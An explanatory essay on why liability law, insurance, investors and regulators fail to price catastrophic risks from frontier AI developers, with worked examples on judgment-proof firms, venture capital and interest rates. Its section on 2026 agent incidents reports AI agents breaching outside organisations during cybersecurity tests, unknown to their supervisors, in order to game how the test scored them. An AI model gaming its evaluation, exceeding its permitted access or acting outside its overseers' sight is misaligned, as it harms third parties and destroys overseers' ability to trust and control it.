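# Why regulators and financial markets struggle to price the risks of advanced AI

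## What it means to price a risk, and which AI harms are at issue

To price a risk is to make the party that creates it face a cost close to the expected harm. A factory that pays for the damage it does to a river has a financial reason to pollute less, and the strength of that reason depends on how close the payment is to the damage. The factory can pay before or after the harm, provided it expects to pay. The same idea applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models can injure people who neither built nor bought them, through accidents, deliberate misuse, or behavior that nobody intended. Courts, insurers, investors and governments can all turn such harm into a cost for the developer, but their methods work best for frequent, modest losses, and many of the people who build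 the models worry about losses that are neither frequent nor modest.

### The vocabulary of risk

Pricing a risk starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance each year of a $10 billion accident is an expected loss of $100 million a year. Whoever takes on this risk for someone else will usually charge more than that, because a single bad year could ruin them. The extra is called the risk premium. If an insurer charged $130 million a year, the risk premium would be $30 million, ignoring running costs.

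An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it, as when a chatbot sold to advertisers fills the internet with falsehoods that other people have to sort out. Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that organisations building AI systems do not bear the cost of such diffuse harm and so have little incentive to install adequate safeguards. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a driver with full theft cover may stop locking the car. Friedman (2025) notes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that a company that could do more damage than it can pay for, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has the same weak incentive because its victims bear the rest of the loss.

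Tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely event that would cause very large losses, such as a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake under a capital city. Losses are correlated when a shared cause makes many policyholders or investors lose money at once. If thousands of businesses relied on one AI model and a faulty update broke it, they would all file insurance claims in the same week.

Deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, means there is no agreed probability for an event. Unlike a roulette wheel, a machine that no one has yet built has no known odds. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) puts AI harms in this class, arguing that both their likelihood and their severity are indeterminate. Rarity alone would be less of an obstacle, because an insurer can price a one-in-a-million event if it trusts that figure.

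### How a harm becomes a cost to the developer

Damages are the most direct route. Someone injured by an AI system sues and shows that the developer was responsible, and a court orders the developer to pay. If every victim could do this and the developer could always pay, its expected bill would equal the expected loss, and it would gain from any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Damages therefore require an identifiable cause, a living claimant and a solvent defendant. Tracing the cause is already hard. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer such as Meta. If the advice is wrong, the patient has a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the law has not settled whether the model's developer is responsible. Tran also mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing after ChatGPT falsely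 implicated him in a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead.

Insurance makes customers pay for a risk before any harm occurs. The insurer estimates what a customer is likely to owe, adds a risk premium, and can charge less to customers who take more care. To do this, it needs a usable estimate of the probability of loss, customers whose losses do not coincide, and enough capital to survive a bad year. It also needs a working law of damages, because a developer that does not expect to lose in court has little reason to buy liability cover. An insurer that cannot estimate the probability of loss may exclude the risk from the policy.

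Investors put a price on a developer's risks whenever they lend to it or buy its shares. If they expect damages, fines or lost customers, they demand a higher return, so the developer pays more for capital than a safer rival does. But this cost of capital reflects only the losses that investors expect the company to bear. Harm to strangers that never leads to a lawsuit, a penalty or a lost contract gives shareholders no financial reason to sell. Pricing risk this way also requires investors who have some estimate of the odds and who expect to be around to collect their returns.

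The state can act without waiting for a claimant. It can tax a dangerous activity, fine a company afterwards, or impose a rule that takes money and time to comply with. A fine works only if the company still exists and can pay. To set a tax rate, the legislature needs an estimate of the harm. A rule doesn't require an exact figure, but somebody still has to judge that the precaution is worth the expense and delay, and then enforce it. Restrictions can also come suddenly. On 12 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which were already on the market. The institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, had just closed a poll in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European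 Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

### Three sizes of harm

Ordinary losses are those that a company or its insurer can pay. Tran, using a classification from Louis Pauly, notes that private insurance works best where the victims are identifiable, the harm is quantifiable and the response is quick. Tran also reports that major insurers have begun to pilot policies for losses from chatbot errors. Losses of this size can still add up. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. But that total consists of many separate frauds, each with a victim and a dollar amount. The difficulty is connecting a particular fraud to a particular model.

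The next, larger category of harm is disasters that the responsible company could not pay for. Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion, as yardsticks for what an attack on infrastructure or an engineered virus might do. He doubts that any single AI company could cover damages on that scale. According to Kommersant's report on a Politico poll, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of runaway models might take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked machines, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Courts could still award damages after such an event, but the victims or taxpayers would bear whatever the company could not pay.

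Civilisational loss means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. No payment would be possible afterwards, because no claimant, court or insurer would remain, or none with any power to act. The threat of damages or fines afterwards therefore cannot deter it, however strict the law, so any price has to take effect beforehand. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would pose nearly the same problem, because survivors could make claims but no private company or insurer could pay them.

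### The agent incidents of 2026

The AI harms that have drawn the most attention this year were ordinary in scale. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scoring them and to game it.

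Hugging Face had no part in the arrangement, and the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know of the intrusion, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek. The immediate burden of dealing with the intrusion fell on an outsider, which makes it an externality. Bloomberg does not put a monetary value on the damage. Other model providers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents involved three outside organisations and that a malicious software package from one of its models ran on 15 systems.

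These cases seem the best suited to a damages claim, because the victims are known, investigators have traced the cause, and the developers are rich. But a victim still has to sue, and a commercial partner or a takeover target may prefer not to. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical prospectus, jokes that companies hacked by an AI developer are likelier to sell themselves to Nvidia, an allusion to the chipmaker's purchase of Hugging Face. OpenAI may have suffered in another way, though not one that compensates Hugging Face. Kommersant reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not offer its shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns.

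### How far the probability estimates diverge

Informed forecasters do not expect AI harms well short of extinction to be rare. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answers were 62%, 70% and 35%. These figures overstate the chance of a disaster too large for a big developer to pay for, since such a developer could compensate the families of 50 people. The experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies a roughly 15% chance of one by that date.

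A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study published in June 2026 reached much more alarming figures, despite what looks like a higher threshold for catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to prove catastrophic by 2030. The study defined catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or "civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy". The last criterion may explain part of the difference in estimates, since it requires neither deaths nor a measurable loss.

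Estimates of the very largest harms vary even more, and they come from very different kinds of exercise. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the research group AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues to take a survey in December 2024, but released the results only in September 2026. About 10% replied, and the organisers think that researchers at frontier developers were probably under-represented. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics examined their disagreement in April and May 2023. The institute's 2026 panel also gave figures for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI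 systems act as people intend), published a personal estimate, which Fox Business quoted in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By when | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group concerned about AI, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute |
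| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people killed | 2100 | Median 5% | Insider.gr |
| Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people killed | 2100 | Median 2.4% | Insider.gr |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | All humans killed | Within a decade | Over 10% | Fox Business |

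Some of this spread arises because the questions cover different events (extinction, disempowerment or the death of a tenth of humanity) and different deadlines. Wording also matters. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* in Scientific American. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and got the opposite impression from AI Impacts. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results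 suggest researchers are not concerned about this threat.

Experts and superforecasters disagree even when they answer the same question. The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 is about half the experts'. The gap over extinction was wider in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which covered catastrophes from every cause. Experts put the chance at 6% and superforecasters at 1%, according to the institute's announcement of the results. Superforecasters' good record on short-range questions is some reason to trust them, though nobody has a record on questions about 2100. Assumptions about the speed of AI progress matter even more than the choice of forecaster. In 2026 the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

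An underwriter could do little with such numbers. If, for illustration, the loss were $16 trillion, the figure Friedman cites for the pandemic, the expected loss would be about $19 billion using the sceptics' 2023 estimate of 0.12% and $3.2 trillion using the concerned group's 20%.

Several researchers' estimates are too high to fit the label "low-probability", which writers on the subject often apply to these harms. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" in remarks that The Jerusalem Post quoted in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, SMARTmania reports. Both spoke in a series of interviews whose organisers concede that the sample is unrepresentative. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks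 containment* (2026), cautions that inside a laboratory a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, the figure is poorly suited to calculating an expected loss. Hubinger also said that he considers the risk from present models low and is concerned about a future superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. An insurer or investor examining a developer's current products would therefore be assessing the part of the danger that he considers small.

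The risk is not negligible even on the lower estimates. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was a 0.1% chance of losing a tenth of the world's population. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of some 800,000 lives within five years.

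## Why AI companies and their investors bear only part of a catastrophic loss

When deciding how much to spend on safety, a judgment-proof developer has no financial reason to consider harm it could never pay for, and neither do the people who finance it.

### The judgment-proof problem

In the standard analysis of this problem, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) observed that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, since either would take everything he owns. Companies are in the same position. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

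A firm with assets A and a probability p of causing harm L expects to pay p × min(L, A), where min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A. The expected loss to society is p × L. The two figures are equal as long as the firm can pay in full. Once L exceeds A, the expected loss to society keeps rising with L, while the firm's expected payment stays at p × A. The table shows this for a developer with $100 billion of assets and a 1% chance of causing each harm, assuming that the victims win every case. Two of the amounts are comparisons Friedman uses, the cost of Hurricane Katrina and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

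| Harm | Society's expected loss | Developer's expected payment | Share the developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $125 billion (Katrina) | $1.25 billion | $1 billion | 80% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $16 trillion (pandemic) | $160 billion | $1 billion | 0.6% |

Suppose the developer could halve the chance of the $1 trillion disaster by spending $3 billion. This would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion, so the money would be well spent. But it would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $0.5 billion. A developer that considered only its own finances would refuse, even if the courts held it liable for all the harm.

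Precautions that make a disaster smaller can be financially worthless to the developer. If they reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion, the developer would still go bankrupt and would save no money. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. He argues that the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent further deaths.

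Shavell distinguishes two mistakes that follow from this. A firm may take too few precautions, as in the $3 billion example, or engage in an activity it should have avoided altogether. Suppose a new model's entire value of $4 billion goes to its developer, and the model carries the 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The developer would release it, because $4 billion exceeds its expected payment of $1 billion. Society would lose, because the expected harm is $10 billion.

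The size of the problem also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that negligence gives a poorly capitalised firm a stronger incentive to take care, because due care removes its liability instead of only making an accident less likely. In the worked example, a developer under strict liability would need $600 billion of assets for the $3 billion measure to be worth its cost. Under negligence, it would need $300 billion if a court would treat the measure as due care. A developer with $100 billion would refuse the measure under either rule. The negligence figure assumes that the court knows which precautions to require. A developer that met the standard would also pay nothing for any harm that still occurred.

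A firm in this position has little reason to buy liability insurance. Full cover against the $1 trillion disaster, priced at the expected loss, would cost the developer $10 billion, and $9 billion of that would cover losses the developer would never have borne. Shavell finds that a firm indifferent to risk will buy no cover in these circumstances, which is the usual argument for making cover compulsory.

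Studies of environmental damage in other industries found strong signs of this effect, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025). Trout has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because his article recommends an insurance mandate and he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. He states that his employer did not fund the research. However, Trout also reports that a firm that may go bankrupt pays for precautions partly with money its victims would otherwise have received, which makes precautions cheaper for it. This discount matters little for rare disasters. In the worked example, it would be worth only $15 million to the developer, against a cost of $3 billion.

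### Limited liability and venture capital

Limited liability also protects shareholders, who can lose what they paid for their shares but do not owe the company's debts. Someone who owns 0.01% of the $100 billion developer has $10 million at stake. A proportional share of a $1 trillion disaster would be $100 million, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $90 million. The shareholder therefore has no more financial reason than the managers to want the $3 billion measure.

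Courts occasionally hold a shareholder or parent company liable for a firm's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Without such a ruling, a rich owner can keep their money and let the company fail. Elon Musk could do this with his AI company, xAI, although Trout treats his fortune, then about $374 billion, as one reason to think that xAI could pay a large claim.

Venture capital strengthens the incentive to take risks. A venture fund buys shares in young companies, many of which fail, and makes most of its profit from a few winners. The fund can lose only its stake in each company, but a winner can return that stake many times over. Trout argues that this "hits-based" approach strongly rewards high-risk ventures with very fast growth targets.

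Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten AI start-ups. It can choose companies that grow carefully or companies that rush, some of which could do serious harm when they fail.

| | Careful companies | Companies that rush |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a company succeeds | 50% | 10% |
| Fund's payout from a success | $30 million | $200 million |
| Fund's payout from a failure | $0 | $0 |
| Expected payout from all ten | $150 million | $200 million |
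| Chance that a company fails and causes a $5 billion disaster | 0% | 1% |
| Expected harm to outsiders from all ten | $0 | $500 million |

Backing the companies that rush raises the fund's expected payout by a third, even with about a 35% chance that none of the ten succeeds. It also creates an expected loss to outsiders ten times the fund's gain. The disasters add nothing to the fund's losses, because it would have lost its $10 million on those companies anyway.

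The fund's managers have an even stronger reason to choose the risky portfolio. They usually receive about a fifth of any profit and do not have to repay investors for a loss. If the ten companies succeed or fail independently, the managers' expected share of the profit is about $11 million with the careful companies and $27 million with the risky ones. That is an increase of about 150%, compared with 33% for the fund's expected payout.

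Investors may also sell their shares before a catastrophe happens. A typical fund lasts about ten years, so it has to sell its shares to another company or on the stock market within that period. If a developer had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a fund that held its shares for four years would face a total chance of roughly 2%. The buyer would face the risk after that and might pay a little less because of it. But the buyer also has limited liability, so the discount would cover only the possible loss of its investment. The developer's managers may also leave before a rare accident happens. Trout quotes the accident researcher John Downer, who notes that management jobs last only a few years, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing such accidents.

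Early investors in a successful AI company can make very large profits. Anthropic was worth about $20 billion in 2024 and about $1.3 trillion after it listed its shares in November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Menlo Ventures, two of its early investors, made billions. A fund that had declined to invest on safety grounds would have missed one of the most profitable investments of the decade and earned nothing for declining to finance the risk.

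Venture capital explains developers' past growth better than it explains their current financing. Alongside its listing, Anthropic raised $26 billion from large companies including Nvidia, Google and Advanced Micro Devices, and asset managers and hedge funds placed large orders for its shares. Some of these investors do not have to sell within ten years, but they all have limited liability.

### What AI investors ask about

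There is little direct evidence of how investors assess catastrophic AI risk. Most of what investors and their advisers have published concerns whether a company will make money. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), a guide from the University of Tennessee, suggests that investors use a first 15-minute call to ask for a live demonstration with inputs they choose themselves, the gross margin on AI revenue, and the names of the three biggest business customers. The first risk it describes is that a company claims to use AI but secretly relies on human labour. These are sensible questions for screening a start-up, but a company could answer all three well and still be building something dangerous. Investors might examine safety at a later stage.

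Surveys suggest that venture investors care about what they call responsible AI. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) collected answers from 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026, supplemented by 30 interviews with venture investors and the people whose money they manage. Of the 56, 73% thought that companies with better data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83% of those with more than five years' experience. Over 90% saw major investment opportunities in products that make AI more trustworthy, such as systems for checking and governing it.

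The survey comes from organisations that promote responsible investment, so investors who share that interest were probably more willing to take part. The answers also concern practices that are good for business. An investor can believe that responsible companies earn more and still have no reason to pay for a precaution that costs $3 billion and saves the company $0.5 billion.

Venture funds may face pressure from their own investors. According to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, American pension funds and similar investors appear to be asking venture managers how they handle AI risk, and about half of the managers surveyed expect the subject to come up when they next raise money. This could make managers more careful about ordinary harms, which might embarrass a pension fund or reduce its returns. It would give them less reason to guard against a disaster whose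 losses fall mainly on people outside the fund.

### Racing, shared research and expected rescues

Even a developer with unlimited money might take too little care. Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion among the largest AI companies, though he and Weil had both previously thought it was. He expects that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is an appeal to intuition, but it points to several pressures that Shavell's formula leaves out.

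The most obvious pressure against spending on safety is the race for customers and more capable models. When Trout wrote, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its latest annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected an enormous market. Companies in such a race still pay for some kinds of safety, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts, because that would win customers. Preventing a disaster that may never happen, and whose victims may not be customers, offers no comparable advantage.

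Trout supports this with press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after releasing the model, and with OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on control of future superhuman systems. He also cites an AI Impacts survey in which 70% of researchers thought safety research should have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question listed biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, which Trout takes as a sign that research on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. This is plausible, though a small change in wording can affect such answers for other reasons. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns suggests that competition alone does not determine a developer's timetable. But according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's listing has increased the pressure on OpenAI to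 go public, perhaps as early as 2027.

The fear of going out of business can lead a developer to spend either more or less on safety. Economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, point out that the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Suppose that the developer in the worked example expects future profits worth $700 billion. It now has $800 billion to lose, so halving the 1% chance of disaster reduces its expected loss by $4 billion, and the $3 billion measure becomes worthwhile. But if the measure also delays the next model and raises the chance of losing those profits to a rival by one percentage point, the delay adds an expected cost of $7 billion, and the developer will refuse again. Trout thinks that start-ups with large losses are usually more like the developer facing a delay, because falling behind is a more immediate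 threat to them than a lawsuit over a rare catastrophe.

Competitors can also use the results of a company's safety research. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) argues that a discovery in this field is a public good, because one company's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, and it is hard to exploit the idea without revealing it. If a discovery costs $3 billion and would save five developers $1 billion each, the research is worth $5 billion to the industry, but no single company will spend $3 billion to save $1 billion. Fully enforced damages would not solve this problem. Trout adds that basic research into controlling AI systems has high upfront costs and an uncertain result, unlike the small improvements to established training methods that companies already finance.

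Developers may also expect the government to help, which weakens their incentive to take care. Trout calls this effect "charity hazard". If the developer in the worked example thought taxpayers would cover half of its bill, its expected payment would fall from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, and the saving from the $3 billion measure would fall to $0.25 billion. Besides a bailout, help could include emergency services, relief for victims, cheap loans or government contracts. Such help is most likely if the disaster is very large and the government regards the company as essential to the economy or national security.

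This distortion is more speculative than the others. Trout looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the government gave the responsible companies fairly little charity of this sort, although they relied on its emergency response. He also observes that a disaster might lead to harsh regulation instead of a rescue. A developer that expected to lose its licence would have more reason to be careful.

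Finally, the people who run AI companies may misjudge the danger. Founders of technology companies tend to be optimistic, overconfident and tolerant of risk, according to research that Trout cites, and venture capitalists favour such people. Competition can make this worse, because the developer willing to build the most powerful system fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Companies can correct their misjudgments of frequent accidents through experience, but they have little experience of rare ones.

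Trout's evidence here concerns entrepreneurs in general, and AI founders are unusual because several of them speak openly about catastrophe. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there was a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Such founders can still be optimistic about their own company, believing it is less likely than its rivals to cause one.

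### Whether wealth, reputation or self-interest fills the gap

The simplest objection is that frontier developers are now very rich. Trout tests this with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay. In 2025, he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI might be unable to unless investors gave them more money. That judgement already looks outdated for Anthropic, which has since raised $107 billion in its listing and the accompanying private sale of shares. But the company is still unprofitable, and Hindustan Times reports that it has some $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres, so much of its cash is already earmarked.

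A company's wealth seems to solve the problem for ordinary losses. It can also restore much of the incentive to prevent somewhat larger losses, because shareholders care about the company's market value even though victims cannot collect it in cash. If the owners of a $1.3 trillion company thought a $1 trillion disaster would wipe out their shares, they would expect to lose at least as much as the victims and would want the company to pay for the $3 billion measure. The victims might still receive very little, since most of the shares' value comes from future profits that would disappear.

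Society should be willing to spend up to $80 billion to reduce the probability of a $16 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The owners of a $1.3 trillion company that might cause it would be willing to spend only $6.5 billion, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. They would spend less if they thought that courts might not hold the company responsible or that a subsidiary could absorb the claim. If the disaster ended civilisation, the company could not compensate anyone.

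Reputation also gives a developer a reason to take care, especially where customers can see the harm. Users notice when a chatbot gives bad answers or damages their files, and they can switch to a competitor. A third party whose systems a model attacks can't respond this way if it isn't a customer. A major disaster would frighten customers even if it didn't harm them directly, but they might abandon the whole industry, so a careless company's more careful rivals would bear part of the damage.

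The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of every American nuclear operator. The operators then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and puts pressure on badly run ones. Trout considers it an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but the operators founded it only after the accident, and the threat of government action helped make it effective. A shared reputation may therefore improve safety after a disaster that the industry survives, but it offers little protection against a first disaster too large for the industry to survive, and none against extinction.

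A founder also has a personal reason to avoid catastrophe, which is that he could die in it. Shavell's basic model counts only the money an injurer can lose, but someone who expects to die in a disaster has much more at stake. This is the only private incentive that becomes stronger as the harm approaches extinction. But it reflects only the founder's own loss, which is far smaller than the harm to everyone else. Some people would accept a 1% chance of their own death for great wealth or fame, but when the risk is human extinction, eight billion others face the same chance of death without having chosen it.

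Competition can weaken even this incentive. If a founder believes that a rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway, stopping will not make him safer. Or he may think that winning makes him safer, for instance because he puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.8% if his company builds the system and 1% if the rival does. Trout argues that industry leaders do see the race this way. Ordinary losses do not threaten the founder's life, and his fortune may matter more. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders was worth over $20 billion after the listing, according to Hindustan Times, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

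Some developers, including Anthropic with its special voting structure, have tried to give people other than ordinary shareholders power over important decisions. In principle, directors with a duty to the public could approve the $3 billion measure despite its effect on profits, whatever the size of the potential harm, including extinction. If directors can act on that duty, governance is the most complete of the answers considered here.

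In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not keep the company intact if the staff left. Directors who wanted to delay a valuable model could face similar resistance from employees who own shares and from investors whose money the company still needs.

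The "universal owner" argument is based on the rest of an investor's portfolio. Pension funds and managers of index funds own small parts of thousands of companies, so an accident that damages the whole economy hurts them even if the developer's own loss is capped. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company and, after any compensation, $600 billion of the $1 trillion disaster falls on listed companies other than the developer. Adding the developer's own $100 billion loss brings the total across the market to $700 billion. The $3 billion measure costs the fund $150 million through its shares in the developer, but it halves the 1% chance of the disaster, which saves the fund an expected $175 million. The fund should therefore want the measure, even though an investor who owned only the developer would oppose it.

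The result depends on how much of the harm falls on listed companies. If other listed companies lost less than $500 billion, the fund would oppose the measure too. Deaths, damage to public services and losses to people without investments do not directly reduce its returns. A universal owner also benefits if AI makes its other companies more profitable, so it may want faster development. It can influence the developer only if it has enough votes, and founders with special shares can prevent that. The managers of such funds invest other people's money and usually earn fees that depend on the amount they manage.

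Large diversified investors want to own frontier developers. Hindustan Times reports that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, asked for about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and received roughly half. It is unclear whether BlackRock considered what an accident could do to its other holdings. Such an investor has little reason to intervene over ordinary losses, because they do little damage to the rest of its portfolio. Its reason to intervene is strongest for disasters that harm many businesses but leave the economy functioning. A civilisational loss would destroy the entire portfolio, so the investor has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the portfolio's value.

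## What interest rates and share prices can reveal about AI catastrophe

Investors who feared that a catastrophe would destroy everything they owned would have less reason to save, so they would lend less and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Economists have therefore looked at interest rates and share prices for signs of what investors expect from AI. Even a clear sign would not mean that a dangerous developer was paying for the risk it created, because more careful rivals and unrelated businesses would face the same higher rates. But the sign would show that investors had formed an estimate of the risk, which insurers and legislators could use.

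### Why explosive growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. In a January 2023 blog post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real rates should rise if investors expect advanced AI, whether they think it will make everyone rich or kill everyone. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save for then.

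The argument rests on a standard equation called the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction shown separately, it is roughly:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual probability of extinction + (growth rate × aversion to uneven consumption)

Impatience is the preference for having something now instead of later. Aversion to uneven consumption is how much people dislike being poor in one year and rich in another. Chow and colleagues set this aversion at 1, so each extra percentage point of growth adds one percentage point to the interest rate.

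If impatience is 1% and the economy grows by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues examined.

If growth stays at 2% but there is a 1% chance of extinction each year, the real rate rises from 3% to 4%. A bond that pays out in 30 years loses about a quarter of its value, because there is a 74% chance that anyone will be alive to receive the money. The equation is less accurate for very large risks. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If she borrows $10 without interest, she expects to repay $5 on average, so borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%.

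Most published estimates of extinction risk are too low to show up clearly in interest rates. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, so ten-year rates would be roughly one percentage point higher if all investors agreed with him. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimate is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Even if every such catastrophe meant extinction, that would add less than a tenth of a point to rates, which is hard to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements.

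Expected growth has a much larger effect. Chow and colleagues modelled the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They used forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the chance of its arrival at 2% a year until 2030, rising to 4% a year by the late 2030s. They assumed a 15% chance that it would cause extinction, and that it would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. The 30-year real interest rate in the model rose from 2.8% to 5.9%. When they varied the probability of extinction from zero to 100%, the rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A very high interest rate would therefore suggest that investors expected something drastic, but it would not show whether they expected to survive it.

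### The evidence, and what else moves interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, compared the yields on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found that higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth. They also found a similar link between real rates and expected growth across 89 countries, using professional forecasts to remove expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. The four-country comparison provides less independent evidence than it seems to, because its periods overlap and the four economies often grow and shrink together.

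The evidence on extinction is much weaker, since nobody can measure how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of individuals who learned that they would live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people plan less for a future they do not expect to see. But the people in them knew that their families would outlive them, which would not be true of human extinction.

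The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Pricing in Cotra's forecasts would have raised it by about three percentage points, and pricing in a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have raised it by 6.5. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought such AI was a long way off or bonds were badly mispriced.

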